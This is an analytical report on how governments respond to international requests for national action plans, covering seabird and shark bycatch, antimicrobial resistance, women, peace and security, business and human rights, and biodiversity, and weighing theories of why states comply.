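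The Falkland Islands, a British overseas territory, provide the best example of a plan followed by measured improvement. Some of its fishing boats catch Patagonian toothfish with longlines, which carry thousands of baited hooks. Albatrosses and petrels dive for the bait as the crew sets the line, get hooked and drown.

In 2004 the Falklands government adopted a seabird plan for its longline fishery, with a target of cutting deaths to 0.05 birds per 1,000 hooks (one bird for every 20,000 hooks) during the life of the plan. In 2007–8 the boats caught no birds, according to Good, Baker and colleagues in *National Plans of Action (NPOAs) for reducing seabird bycatch*. In its next plan, from 2011, the government aimed to stay at zero. The improvement seems to have come quickly. MercoPress, a news agency covering the South Atlantic, reported 90 percent fewer deaths in the year after the plan took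 effect, in *Falkland Islands approves plan to further reduce seabird deaths by trawl fishing* (2010).

The main new measure in the plan was the tori line, a line with streamers that a boat tows above its hooks to scare birds away. Domingo, Jiménez and colleagues tested it on thirteen fishing trips in the southwest Atlantic, setting longlines with and without a tori line in random order (*Effectiveness of tori line use to reduce seabird bycatch*, 2017). They caught 43 birds in 49 sets without the line and 7 birds in 51 sets with it. The catch per 1,000 hooks fell from 0.85 birds to 0.13, or about 85 percent.

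The Falklands government adopted a plan that introduced tori lines, which are known to work, and seabird deaths fell by about as much as one would expect from their use. No shark plan has a comparable record. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison in one fishery, and it doesn't show whether the government would have required tori lines without the plan. The government also used other measures. Gummery (2020), in *Are National Plans of Action protecting seabirds from fisheries*, believes that plans have helped some states to cut seabird deaths dramatically, but notes that the Falklands authorities were also clamping down on illegal fishing. He works for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, and is one of Good's co-authors, so his assessment is not independent of Good's. The government also used licence conditions, according to *New National Plan of Action for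 Reducing Incidental Catch of Seabirds*, published by ACAP, the international agreement on albatrosses and petrels.

South Georgia, another British territory in the South Atlantic, is a rough comparison. Its longliners also fish for toothfish, and in 1996 they killed more than 5,000 birds, or 0.59 per 1,000 hooks. The rate later fell below 0.01, according to a British Antarctic Survey paper described by MercoPress (2021). South Georgia is not among the 14 governments and other entities whose seabird plans Good and colleagues found. The treaty commission for Antarctic marine life sets the fishing rules in its waters. A very similar fishery achieved a very similar result without a national seabird plan, which suggests that the changes on the boats reduced the deaths and that a plan is one of several ways to bring about those changes.

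The United States wrote its seabird plan in 2001, but the improvement researchers measured there followed regulations. In its tuna longline fishery in the central North Pacific, the seabird catch rate fell by 67 percent after the rules took effect, according to *Investigating weighted fishing hooks for seabird bycatch mitigation*. Seabird catches then rose over the following decade as fishing increased and more albatrosses gathered around the boats, reaching an estimated 1,002 birds in 2019. Even a measure that works may need tightening later, so states have a practical reason to review their plans, as FAO requests.

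The Falklands target was unusual even among seabird plans. Good and colleagues reviewed 16 of these plans and found that only 4 had a specific, measurable objective for reducing bird deaths. Only three had a threshold that would trigger action by the authorities. New Zealand's was the only one with a measurable objective for bird populations, which was to move species at high or very high risk from fishing into a lower risk category. New Zealand developed 36 performance measures for its 2020 seabird plan and promised annual progress reports, according to BMIS's *New Zealand National Plan of Action* (2020), an entry in a database on accidental catches.

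The same country's reviewers struggled to assess its shark plan for lack of performance measures, so administrative competence alone can't explain the difference. The reason is probably that seabirds are an easier problem, though this is an inference. An observer on deck can count dead birds per 1,000 hooks. Fishers also have their own reason to keep birds away, because every bird that takes bait leaves an empty hook, whereas sharks are often worth money.

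There is a similar contrast within the Falklands. The government also wrote a seabird plan for its trawlers, which drag nets instead of setting hooks, but Good and colleagues found no specific and measurable objective in it. According to the ACAP page, the trawl fleet still catches seabirds. The weaker objective may not be the reason, because trawlers kill birds in different ways than boats that set hooks.

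### From the 2001 request on illegal fishing to a binding treaty

Illegal fishing is the only one of the four subjects on which FAO's members have since made a binding treaty. They adopted the Port State Measures Agreement in 2009, eight years after the request for national plans, and it entered into force in 2016. It requires governments to check whether a foreign vessel has been fishing legally before letting it into port. A vessel that can't enter a port has nowhere to land its catch, so the treaty works even against ships whose own governments don't control them.

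Membership has grown well beyond the states that first signed. By September 2026 the treaty had 86 parties representing 110 FAO members (the EU counts as one party), and officials were carrying out more than 22,000 inspections a year in almost 700 ports, according to FAO. These figures show that governments apply the treaty, but they don't measure how much illegal fishing it has prevented.

The clearest link between the two texts is that Article 1 of the treaty defines illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing by referring to paragraph 3 of the 2001 plan. The negotiators therefore did not have to agree on a new definition, which probably made their work easier. The binding treaty drew on the voluntary plan in this way, but that doesn't show that the treaty would have failed without it, or that the plans written by individual states contributed anything.

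FAO's 2012 review offers a little evidence on the last point. Of the 26 large shark-catching governments, 12 had signed the treaty by then. Another 6 (Argentina, India, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and Thailand) had not signed but had a plan on illegal fishing or something similar. For those six, at least, having a plan did not quickly lead to accepting a binding duty. FAO did not list which of the 12 signatories also had plans, so the review does not show whether governments with plans were more likely to sign.

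FAO reports in a 2025 submission to the UN that eight countries and the EU have committed about 36.9 million dollars since 2017 to a programme that helps states apply the treaty and related texts on illegal fishing. Up to 71 FAO members have received help, including some that have not joined the treaty.

In the same submission, FAO lists the international plans among the non-binding texts it considers when helping governments draft fisheries laws. Cambodia, for example, approved a new fisheries law in May 2025 that FAO had helped to draft. A request for a national plan could therefore influence fisheries management in a country that never wrote one, and a count of national plans would not include that influence. It is hard to say how often this happens, because FAO's lawyers also draw on treaties, court rulings and many other voluntary texts.

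## What happened when states were asked for plans in other fields?

Only two governments had a shark plan by FAO's deadline. In 2015 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of World Health Organization (WHO) member states, asked countries for national plans on drug-resistant infections and also gave them two years. By that deadline 79 countries had a plan, and nearly all countries have one now. But in 2024 only 18 governments reported that their national budget included money for the plan.

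### The 2015 request on antimicrobial resistance

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites evolve so that the drugs used against them stop working. Resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021. Governments can slow resistance by preventing infections, controlling how doctors and farmers use antibiotics, and tracking which drugs still work. This work involves several ministries, which is one reason to ask for a national plan.

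In 2014 the World Health Assembly urged states to develop or strengthen national plans on antimicrobial resistance, but that clause set no deadline. Its next resolution on the subject, *Global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2015), urged states "to have in place" national plans by the Assembly's seventieth session, in May 2017, and to align them with the global plan it had just adopted. It also urged them to find the people and money to carry the plans out. "Urges" is near the strong end of the scale of verbs usually used in resolutions, and "to have in place" leaves a government less discretion than FAO's "should strive".

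The Assembly asked WHO's Director-General to help countries, especially poorer ones, develop a way of monitoring progress, and to report back in 2017, 2019 and 2021. The main tool became an annual survey in which officials assess their own country. Anyone can look up each country's answers online.

By May 2017, 79 of WHO's 194 members (41 percent) had a plan. In the next survey, 93 countries reported one, according to Healio (2018), a medical news service. Officials knew of at least seven more, and 51 countries said they were working on a plan. In 2019 the World Health Assembly stressed the need to write and implement plans faster.

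The number then rose to 170 in 2024, according to *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a joint report by WHO, FAO, the UN Environment Programme and the World Organisation for Animal Health. The latest count is 173, from the survey described in WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026). Most governments missed the Assembly's deadline, but nine years later about nine in ten had done what it asked.

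Part of the recent rise may be due to more countries answering the survey. Between 2022 and 2024 the share of all WHO members reporting a plan rose from 77 to 88 percent, while the number of countries answering rose from 166 to 186. Among those that answered, the share with a plan stayed at about 90 percent. Some of the new respondents had probably written their plans earlier without reporting them. The four agencies also mention internal data showing 178 countries with a plan in 2024, eight more than the survey found.

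Still, the response rate is remarkably high for a voluntary exercise. The agencies got answers from 96 percent of WHO's members in 2024, while FAO got answers on fisheries from half of its members in 2022. Counts of these plans could therefore miss far fewer states that neither complied nor answered.

### Plans without a budget

The 2024 survey shows how many governments had a plan and how many had funded it. The percentages below cover the 186 countries that answered, which WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH grouped by World Bank income level.

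| | High income | Upper-middle | Lower-middle | Low income | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a plan | 87% | 92% | 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Says it is implementing the plan | 68% | 61% | 72% | 69% | 67% |
| Plan is costed, budgeted and monitored | 34% | 12% | 34% | 42% | 29% |
| Provision in the national budget | 26% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The poorest countries were the most likely to have a plan, but none of the 73 low-income and lower-middle-income countries reported a provision for it in the national budget. Eighteen governments reported such a provision, and 16 of them were rich.

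The two rows about money measure different things. A plan can list all its costs and sources of funding even if the finance ministry has promised nothing, because the money may come from donors or from the general health budget. This would explain how 42 percent of low-income countries can have a budgeted plan while none has a line for it in the national budget. A missing budget line therefore does not prove that a government is doing nothing. The agencies similarly assume that countries without a budget provision must be paying for their activities in some other way, so they want governments to put the core activities into the ordinary budgets of the ministries concerned.

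Upper-middle-income countries stand out for having many plans but few costed ones. Perhaps donors help the poorest countries cost their plans and leave somewhat richer ones to do it alone, but the survey can't confirm this.

Outside help is modest. The agencies set up a trust fund in 2019 that has worked in 21 countries, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *AMR MPTF Greenlights New Grants to Advance Multisectoral One Health AMR Action*. That is a small fraction of the countries with a plan.

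Countries can also count as "implementing" their plans before measures such as infection control are in place nationwide. In 2024, 69 percent of low-income countries said they were implementing their plans, but only 12 percent had an infection-control programme running in health facilities nationwide. In rich countries the figures were 68 and 63 percent. Most of the low-income countries had an infection-control programme or an operational plan for one, but only on paper or in some facilities.

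How advanced a country seems depends greatly on the standard used. Of the 186 respondents, 142 offered health workers at least some training on resistance. Fourteen, all in the two richer groups, included it systematically in the curriculum.

To address this weakness, the UN General Assembly set a target in 2024 that at least 60 percent of countries, or about 116 of WHO's members, should have funded plans by 2030. The starting point was 18 countries on the strictest reading of "funded", which requires a provision in the national budget.

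In the 2026 survey, 22 percent of countries reported both the necessary funding and full implementation, according to WHO. The figure was 10 percent in 2024, but the agencies changed the questionnaire significantly in 2025, so the share may not have doubled. Figures on coordination are also hard to compare. In 2024, 52 percent of WHO's members had no working arrangement for coordinating the ministries and sectors involved. A year later, the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR put the share lacking a functional approach across sectors at nearly 75 percent. A stricter question is a more plausible explanation for the increase than so many governments dismantling their committees within a year.

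The Assembly has since renewed the request. In May 2026 it adopted a new global plan for 2026 to 2036, according to Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*. The text it considered, the World Health Assembly's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026), was meant to guide countries in updating their national plans. It lists inadequate financing and weak accountability among the main obstacles.

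Ministers are due to discuss funding for work against antimicrobial resistance in Abuja on 6–8 December 2026, at a meeting Nigeria had originally planned for June. Fletcher (2026) reports in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* that they will consider a draft calling on governments to include this spending in routine budgets. Fletcher also describes budget cuts at the UN bodies that are supposed to lead the work. These cuts may weaken the follow-up that made this request unusual.

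### Did the resistance plans reduce resistance?

Any effect of national plans on antimicrobial resistance (AMR) seems to take years to appear. EMJ's *AMR Governance Improving, But Resistance Still Rising* describes an analysis of 269 policy documents from 193 countries, combined with survey and surveillance data. The researchers scored each country's governance of AMR, and the average rose from 30.7 to 44.5 out of 100 between 2017 and 2022. Policy design improved faster than implementation. In the researchers' statistical model, changes in resistance became detectable only about five years after a country introduced its plan.

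If that is right, even the countries that met the 2017 deadline could not have shown results before about 2022. More than half of the 170 countries with a plan in 2024 adopted theirs after the deadline. An evaluation soon after a request can easily find no effect even when one appears later.

*Association between national action and trends in antibiotic resistance* (Jørgensen, Nguyen Thanh and colleagues, 2025) used the first survey, from 2016–17, to score 73 countries from 0 to 4 on how much they were doing about resistance. It then compared each country's average on various indicators in 2000–2008 with its average in 2008–2016. Countries with higher scores had better trends in antibiotic use and in resistance. But the countries where resistance fell had a median score of about 3, so modest action often went with slower growth in resistance rather than a decline.

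This is evidence that national action can work, but it isn't a test of the 2015 request. The outcomes all predate the deadline, and Jørgensen and colleagues assume that most of the action reported in the first survey predated the global plan. The most important data, on resistance, were also available for only 35 countries.

Better plans are also associated with fewer deaths from resistant infections, according to a study summarised in AMR Insights' *Global policy responses to antimicrobial resistance, 2021–22* (2025). Researchers scored 161 countries and territories on 54 indicators, with results ranging from 0 for Djibouti to 100 for Norway. But Norway also has far better hospitals and sanitation than Djibouti, and would have fewer such deaths even without a plan. *Impact of implementation of World Health Organization National Action Plans*, a study of antibiotic use in 37 countries, describes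 the existing evidence of the plans' impact as limited.

### Women, peace and security

In resolution 1325, adopted in October 2000, the UN Security Council urged states to give women a larger part in preventing and resolving conflicts. It did not ask for national plans on women, peace and security, although people often treat them as something it requested. The plan mentioned in the resolution was the Secretary-General's own, for bringing more women into decisions on conflict resolution and peace processes.

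The request came four years later, in October 2004, when a statement by the Council's president welcomed states' efforts to carry out the resolution at home, including through national action plans, and encouraged them to continue. The Security Council can bind states, unlike the World Health Assembly in most of its work, but here it only encouraged them. The statement set no deadline and did not say what a plan should contain.

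Denmark wrote the first plan in 2005, and Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom followed in 2006. By the middle of 2015, 54 countries had one, according to the UN's global study for the resolution's fifteenth anniversary. By the end of 2023, the number had passed 100, more than half of the UN's members. States adopted about five new plans a year in the first decade and slightly more after that, without any deadline.

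The order in which states adopted plans hints at their reasons. Many of the early adopters were European governments at peace, which wrote mainly about their aid, diplomacy and peacekeeping abroad. Such a plan is fairly easy to adopt because it requires little from ministries at home. Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia adopted plans within the same decade, after wars of their own, and conflict-affected states often had help from UN agencies and donors. Imitation, outside support and sincere conviction would all fit this pattern, and adoption dates alone can't distinguish between them.

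In 2019 the UN Secretary-General reported that 41 percent of member states had a plan, but that only 22 percent of those plans included a budget when governments adopted them. That is fewer than 20 countries, close to the 18 that reported a budget provision for resistance in 2024. The similarity is probably a coincidence, since a budget inside a plan is not the same as a provision in the national budget.

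The Council tried to strengthen the request in 2015. In resolution 2242 it called on states to include the subject in their national plans, with sufficient resources, and asked those with plans to report on progress at its yearly open debate. Governments can choose what to report in a debate speech, unlike in the resistance survey.

The United States wrote its first plan in 2011 and went further in 2017, when Congress passed the Women, Peace and Security Act, which requires the government to have a strategy. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in April 2025 that he was ending the Pentagon's programme, he said the department would still do the minimum the statute required. A later government can drop a voluntary plan at will, but the law required this one to keep something in place. It is unclear how much that minimum amounts to in practice.

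### Business and human rights

The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights set out what states and companies should do to prevent and remedy abuses by business. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and in June 2014 it encouraged states to carry them out, including by developing "a national action plan or other such framework". Governments could thus comply with another kind of framework instead of a national plan. Like the request for plans on women, peace and security, this one had no deadline.

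The Council adopted this request without a vote. One day earlier it had decided, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on the same subject. The United States and the Council's EU members voted against the treaty talks. This is a clear example of states agreeing more easily on plans than on obligations. Negotiators were still working on a draft of the treaty in 2025.

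Far fewer governments responded than in the other two fields. Ten years after the Human Rights Council's 2014 request, roughly 30 had a plan, or about 15 percent of the UN's members. The request did not prompt all of these plans. The European Commission had already invited EU members in 2011 to write them by the end of 2012, and the United Kingdom and the Netherlands both published theirs in 2013.

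The follow-up was mostly advice. A UN working group of five experts published guidance on writing a plan, and governments could present their work at an annual forum in Geneva. No survey required nearly every government to say whether it had a plan.

Two campaign networks, the International Corporate Accountability Roundtable and the European Coalition for Corporate Justice, began assessing the plans in 2014. They criticised the early European plans for devoting much of their length to past policies and making vague promises. They also found that governments relied on guiding and encouraging companies and gave too little attention to legal requirements. Both networks campaign for stricter rules, so they could be expected to make the last criticism. An outsider can more easily check whether the promises are vague, and Gilman and colleagues found the same vagueness in the shark plans.

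By contrast, Germany's 2016 plan set a target that by 2020 at least half of German companies with more than 500 employees would have proper procedures for identifying human rights risks. The government said it would consider legislation if they fell short. Its 2020 survey found that only 13 to 17 percent of companies met the standard, and in 2021 parliament passed a law requiring large companies to check their supply chains.

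The companies missed the target, but the plan may still be the most consequential of its kind. Because the government had set a number and a date, nobody could claim that voluntary measures were working. Other factors also helped bring about the law, including a public campaign and a promise in the 2018 coalition agreement. In 2025, a new government moved to weaken the law.

### Biodiversity strategies under a treaty

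Unlike the three voluntary requests, the Convention on Biological Diversity obliges its parties to have a national strategy. In December 2022 the parties agreed on new global targets and asked each party to revise its strategy in line with them before the next conference. That conference opened in Cali, Colombia, in October 2024, so governments had 22 months.

By the end of the Cali conference, 44 of the 196 parties (22 percent) had submitted a revised biodiversity strategy. The share was higher for antimicrobial resistance, where 41 percent of states had a plan two years after the voluntary request.

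The comparison is somewhat unfair to the treaty. Almost every party already had a strategy, so a government that missed the deadline for revising it was not necessarily without a plan. The parties had also allowed governments to submit national targets first and the full strategy later, and 119 had submitted targets by the end of the conference. Finally, the treaty itself requires a strategy, but the deadline came from a decision of the parties, which has less legal force.

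The previous round suggests that many of the late strategies will arrive eventually. The parties had agreed that each should have a revised strategy by 2015, and about 170 had submitted one by 2020. The resistance plans reached much the same level without a treaty. A legal duty to plan therefore does not seem necessary for nearly universal adoption, and it clearly doesn't make governments meet deadlines.

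The legal duty may help in other ways. A party to the convention can't decide that it doesn't need a strategy, as FAO allowed states to do with sharks. The treaty also comes with regular conferences that keep asking for updates, and with a fund, the Global Environment Facility, that pays for much of the planning in developing countries. The parties have produced several rounds of strategies since the 1990s. But the conferences and the money could in principle exist without the legal duty. WHO and its partners, for example, built an annual survey and a small fund around a non-binding resolution.

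The treaty's results were no better. The convention's own assessment in 2020 found that the world had fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets for the decade and partly met six. As with sharks, the plans may still have made some difference.

### The four cases on the five steps

| Step | Antimicrobial resistance | Women, peace and security | Business and human rights | Biodiversity (treaty) |
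|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Urges" (2015), plan due by May 2017 | "Encourages" (2004), no deadline | "Encourages" (2014), no deadline | Legal duty; revision due by October 2024 |
| Adoption | 79 of 194 at the deadline, 173 in 2026 | 54 by mid-2015, over 100 by 2023 | Roughly 30 after ten years | 44 of 196 at the deadline |
| Definite content | 54 plans costed, budgeted and monitored in 2024 | 22% of plans had a budget at adoption (2019) | Early plans mostly vague; Germany set a measurable target | 119 parties had submitted national targets by the end of the Cali conference |
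| Implementation | 124 countries said they were implementing; 18 had a national budget provision (2024) | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Effect | Changes in resistance detectable after about five years in one model | Unclear | Unclear | No global target for 2020 fully met; the strategies' own effect is unclear |

All the figures on antimicrobial resistance are self-reported, and WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH warn of reporting bias and of differences in how countries collect their data. The adoption figures for the other three subjects rest mostly on documents that governments published or submitted, so outsiders can check that a plan exists.

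The table's entries on content and money can't be used to rank the fields. Officials counted a resistance plan as costed only if someone was also monitoring it, while a peace and security plan only had to include a budget when it was adopted. The biodiversity entry covers only targets, not money. The adoption figures also reflect different tasks, since most governments were writing their first plan on resistance but revising an existing strategy on biodiversity.

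## Why do some states comply and others not?

Fewer than a third of the countries and territories that have reported shark catches have written a shark plan, but about nine in ten countries have a plan on drug-resistant infections. Both requests were voluntary, so legal force can't explain the difference. Scholars have proposed several explanations for why states keep some international commitments and neglect others. They developed most of these for treaties, and the explanations need some adjustment to fit a request for a national plan.

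### What the explanations predict

Governments may intend to comply but be unable to. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states usually intend to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove or disprove this. They argue that a government that falls short has rarely decided to cheat. The treaty's text may be unclear, the government may lack staff, money or expertise, or the change may take longer than outsiders expect.

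One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully met the requirement to report their use of these chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, which generally couldn't produce the data without technical help. If national plans work the same way, poor countries should lag behind rich ones, and compliance should rise with time, clearer guidance and outside help.

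Chayes and Chayes also point out that decisions use up government resources. Officials have little time for analysis, so they tend to follow an existing rule instead of weighing its advantages and disadvantages again. This habit favours compliance with a treaty, but it probably favours doing nothing about a voluntary request for a new document, because there is no rule to follow and someone has to persuade busy colleagues to start.

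In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that states mostly comply with treaties but doubt that this means much, because states may mostly sign treaties that ask for little. They give the example of a school board that cuts orchestra rehearsals and finds that the orchestras still make few mistakes. The board might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the orchestras have switched to easier music. They therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

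In one model, two states that both charge tariffs of 100 percent agree to cut them. Each state gains from the agreement but would gain more by cheating while the other complied. The threat that the other state will bring back high tariffs for a while deters cheating. A threat lasting two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even a permanent threat can't deter it on a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions. The general point is that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as an agreement becomes more demanding, so deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

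By this standard, a request for a national plan is very shallow, since a government can comply by writing down what it already does. This suggests that many governments will write plans, that the plans will contain little that is new, and that trouble will start as soon as a measure costs fishers money.

Governments may also imitate their neighbours or want to look responsible. If so, plans should cluster among countries that compare themselves with each other. These plans may also have little substance, because foreign diplomats can see much more easily whether a plan exists than whether anyone applies it.

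Groups inside the country may also use the request to press their government. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai has studied how such groups can enforce international commitments that have no formal enforcement provisions. A conservation group, for example, can hold a minister to a promise in the government's plan. If this pressure matters, states should comply more where such groups are strong and free to campaign, and where the promises are specific enough to quote.

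Finally, outsiders can penalize noncompliance, for instance by closing a market, or reward compliance, for instance by paying for inspectors. States that depend on that market or money should respond quickly, and others hardly at all. The response may fade once the penalty or reward ends.

These explanations can all be partly right. Beth Simmons notes in a review of theories of compliance that scholars who stress shared norms don't deny that powerful states may use coercion to spread them.

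### Evidence on non-binding norms

*Commitment and Compliance*, a study led by Shelton (2000), compared non-binding norms in human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. Shelton presented preliminary findings at a talk summarised on the website of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (Blavin, 1999). States complied better when the norm was specific, when someone monitored it, when a state or group of states took the lead, and when money was available. A link to a binding treaty also helped. Norms against doing something worked better than norms that required action, and states found it easier to follow norms about shared areas than norms that intruded on domestic regulation.

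The shark request had several of these disadvantages. FAO asked for action, much of it domestic, and those who had to change their behaviour were mostly private fishers. Shelton's project included a fisheries case with the opposite features, a series of UN General Assembly resolutions against driftnets from 1989 to 1992. The resolutions were clear, and compliance was high. But in 1992 the United States passed a law that let it ban fish imports from countries that kept using large driftnets on the high seas, so the clear wording may not fully explain the high compliance.

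A more general reason for caution about these findings is that the project covered only commitments that the participants meant to keep. A government that accepted FAO's text because it could safely ignore the text may behave differently, however specific the wording is.

### A statistical test on 164 countries and territories

Gilman and colleagues tested which characteristics of a country predicted whether it had a shark plan. They used a decision tree, which divides countries into groups step by step:

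1. They gave each of the 164 countries and territories one of four ranks: no plan, a draft, an adopted but outdated plan, or an adopted and current plan.
2. They collected nine possible predictors. Six were the size of the shark catch, income per head, an index of economic complexity, coverage by a regional shark plan, membership of an international body that had called for FAO's text to be implemented, and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The other three were UN classifications of the world into 5, 8 and 21 regions.
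3. A program measured how strongly each predictor was associated with the ranks. It then estimated how often an equally strong association would appear if the ranks were shuffled at random among the countries.
4. If the strongest association would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time, the program split the countries into two groups on that predictor. It then repeated the procedure within each group, and stopped when no predictor passed the test.

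The program made only two splits. It first separated countries that landed more than 300 tonnes of sharks and rays a year from those that landed less. It then divided the first group by region, with Africa and Europe on one side and the Americas, Asia and Oceania on the other.

| Group | Countries and territories | No plan or draft | Draft only | Adopted plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 tonnes a year | 83 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
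| Over 300 tonnes, Africa and Europe | 38 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Over 300 tonnes, Americas, Asia and Oceania | 43 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Each of these figures is the share of a group with a particular status, though Gilman and colleagues call them probabilities. In the first group, for instance, about 73 of the 83 countries and territories had neither a plan nor a draft. The figures for drafts, and for adopted plans among small catchers, come from subtraction.

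The split at 300 tonnes is little help in judging any of the theories, since many of the countries with small catches may have had no reason to write a plan. A country's need for a shark plan was probably the most important predictor of whether it had one.

The tree correctly classified 76 percent of the countries, a modest improvement over guessing "no plan" every time, which would have been right for 105 of the 164, or 64 percent. It would probably be less accurate for countries that the researchers had not used to build it.

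Income per head, economic complexity and OECD membership never produced a split in the tree. This is some evidence that poverty isn't the main obstacle to writing a plan, but these factors may still have an effect. The program uses only the strongest predictor at each step, so a predictor that overlaps with it can drop out. The groups also become small after the first splits, and a moderate effect of income could easily fail the test among 38 countries.

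Income per head in 2020 is also a rough measure of whether a fisheries ministry had enough biologists and lawyers in 2004. The study could not test two of the explanations because its predictors did not include the strength of domestic conservation groups or how much fish the country sold to demanding foreign markets.

### Is the regional difference real?

Africa and Europe are in the same group, which is surprising because they differ so much in wealth and government capacity. The EU plan is probably part of the reason. It covers 23 countries in Gilman and colleagues' sample, and they counted all 23 as having no plan because none had its own plan or a draft of one.

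The effect of leaving out the 23 EU countries depends on how many of them land more than 300 tonnes. About 25 of the 38 countries in Africa and Europe that land this much have neither a plan nor a draft. If 10 of those 25 are EU members, leaving them out means 15 of the remaining 28 have neither, or 54 percent. If 15 are EU members, the share falls to 10 of 23, or 43 percent. Both figures are well above the 16 percent in the rest of the world. The difference would disappear only if nearly all 23 EU countries landed more than 300 tonnes, which is unlikely because half of the whole sample lands 300 tonnes or less.

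The coding therefore exaggerates the regional difference but probably didn't create it. It is a bigger problem for interpretation, because grouping Africa with Europe suggests that their countries lack plans for the same reason. An EU member may have written no plan because the EU had already written one, while an African government may have lacked the staff. Combining the regions could also hide an effect of income, since the group would contain both rich and poor countries without plans.

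A regional plan does not have to replace national ones. Under the Pacific Islands' plan, countries should still assess whether they need their own, and the Mediterranean plan encourages national plans. Gilman and colleagues found that coverage by a regional plan did not predict adoption in general. The EU may be a special case because it has much more power over its members' fishing than most regional bodies do.

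### Did pressure from regional bodies produce plans?

Gilman and colleagues suggest that regional fisheries management organisations help explain the difference between regions. Four of the tuna organisations had adopted measures calling on their members to implement FAO's shark text. States with larger catches in the Americas, Asia and Oceania were 1.6 times more likely to belong to one of these four than those in Africa and Europe.

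The wording of such a measure can be almost as soft as FAO's. *Assessment of need for National Plan of Action*, from the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC), quotes the commission's rule that members "should implement, as appropriate" the FAO text. The commission is firmer about reporting. Each member "shall" include in its annual report the results of its assessment of whether it needs a plan, or the status of its plan, so a government that does nothing about sharks has to explain this every year to the other members. Where a plan exists, the reporting form also covers its objectives, the species and fleets it applies to, and how the government will review it.

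Within the Americas, Asia and Oceania group, members of the four bodies were 7.3 times more likely than non-members to have an outdated plan. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.6 to 39.3, so the difference could be fairly small or very large. If 7.3 is an odds ratio, as is common in such comparisons, it could mean that about 75 percent of members and 29 percent of non-members had an outdated plan.

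The regional bodies probably did not make their members neglect their plans. Of the 43 countries in the group, about 27 had an outdated plan, only 4 had a current one, and the other 12 had no plan or only a draft. Most countries without an outdated plan had therefore never adopted one. The 7.3 figure mostly reflects that members were more likely to have written a plan at some point, and nearly all the countries that wrote one let it lapse.

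This fits the idea that pressure can get governments to write plans but not to keep them up to date. The evidence is weak, however, because countries join tuna bodies when they have tuna fleets, and tuna fleets catch many sharks, so members may have had more reason to write a plan anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether members adopted their plans soon after the regional body made its request. The figures do show fairly clearly that the request was not enough to get members to keep their plans up to date, as Gilman and colleagues also conclude.

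### The obstacles that governments report

Some governments also explain what prevents them from carrying out their shark plans. Gilman and colleagues found 203 obstacles in 31 national and regional plans and six later assessments. The most common were:

| Obstacle | Share of the 203 obstacles | Share of the plans that reported obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Poor monitoring of fishing and missing data | 22% | 81% |
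| Gaps in knowledge of the species and stocks | 16% | 71% |
| Weak rules, surveillance and enforcement | 14% | 58% |
| Lack of money | 8% | 45% |
| Too few staff able to identify species | 5% | 35% |
| Poor coordination within or between governments | 5% | 32% |

The list closely matches the capacity explanation. Fischer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2012 about the governments with the 26 largest shark catches. Quite a few of them had trouble monitoring fishing and enforcing the rules, often because they lacked staff and money.

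Governments choose what to report. A ministry can write "insufficient data" without embarrassing anyone, and the phrase may even help it get funding. It is much less likely to write that the fishing industry objected or that the minister was not interested. A report of "insufficient data" can therefore come from a country that can't afford observers on its boats or from one that has decided not to pay for them.

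Downs and colleagues cite evidence that in fisheries, unwillingness to comply can be a larger problem than inability. Compliance with the weakly enforced rules of eleven international fisheries commissions was poor, and the main violators were often developed states. Scholars agreed that these states could have monitored catches, despite the expense, if they had thought it was in their interest. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishers when other countries were likely to ignore the rules.

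The obstacles were also reported only by governments that had written a plan, so they explain poor implementation better than non-adoption. Gilman and colleagues note that the largest shark-catching countries without an adopted plan don't give their reasons in their reports to FAO's Committee on Fisheries. They suspect that lack of money may also prevent some countries from preparing a plan, but the reported obstacles don't show whether it does.

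### Europe's warning cards for illegal fishing

If unwillingness is an important cause of non-compliance, governments are likely to do more when inaction becomes costly. The EU has made inaction expensive in one part of fisheries policy. Since 2010, an EU regulation has required countries that export fish to the EU, or whose flagged vessels supply it, to meet strict standards for preventing illegal fishing.

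According to IUU Watch's *The carding process*, the EU may give a country with inadequate controls a formal warning, known as a yellow card, which begins formal talks about the problems it needs to fix. If the country doesn't fix them, the EU can issue a red card and ban its seafood. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2018) reported that by 2018 the EU had issued yellow cards to 25 countries and red cards to six of them.

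This system puts much more pressure on states than a request for a national plan does. The European Commission, the EU's executive, assesses a state's laws and enforcement rather than whether it has a plan, and can close one of the world's largest seafood markets to that state's exports. The system therefore mostly tests how market pressure affects implementation.

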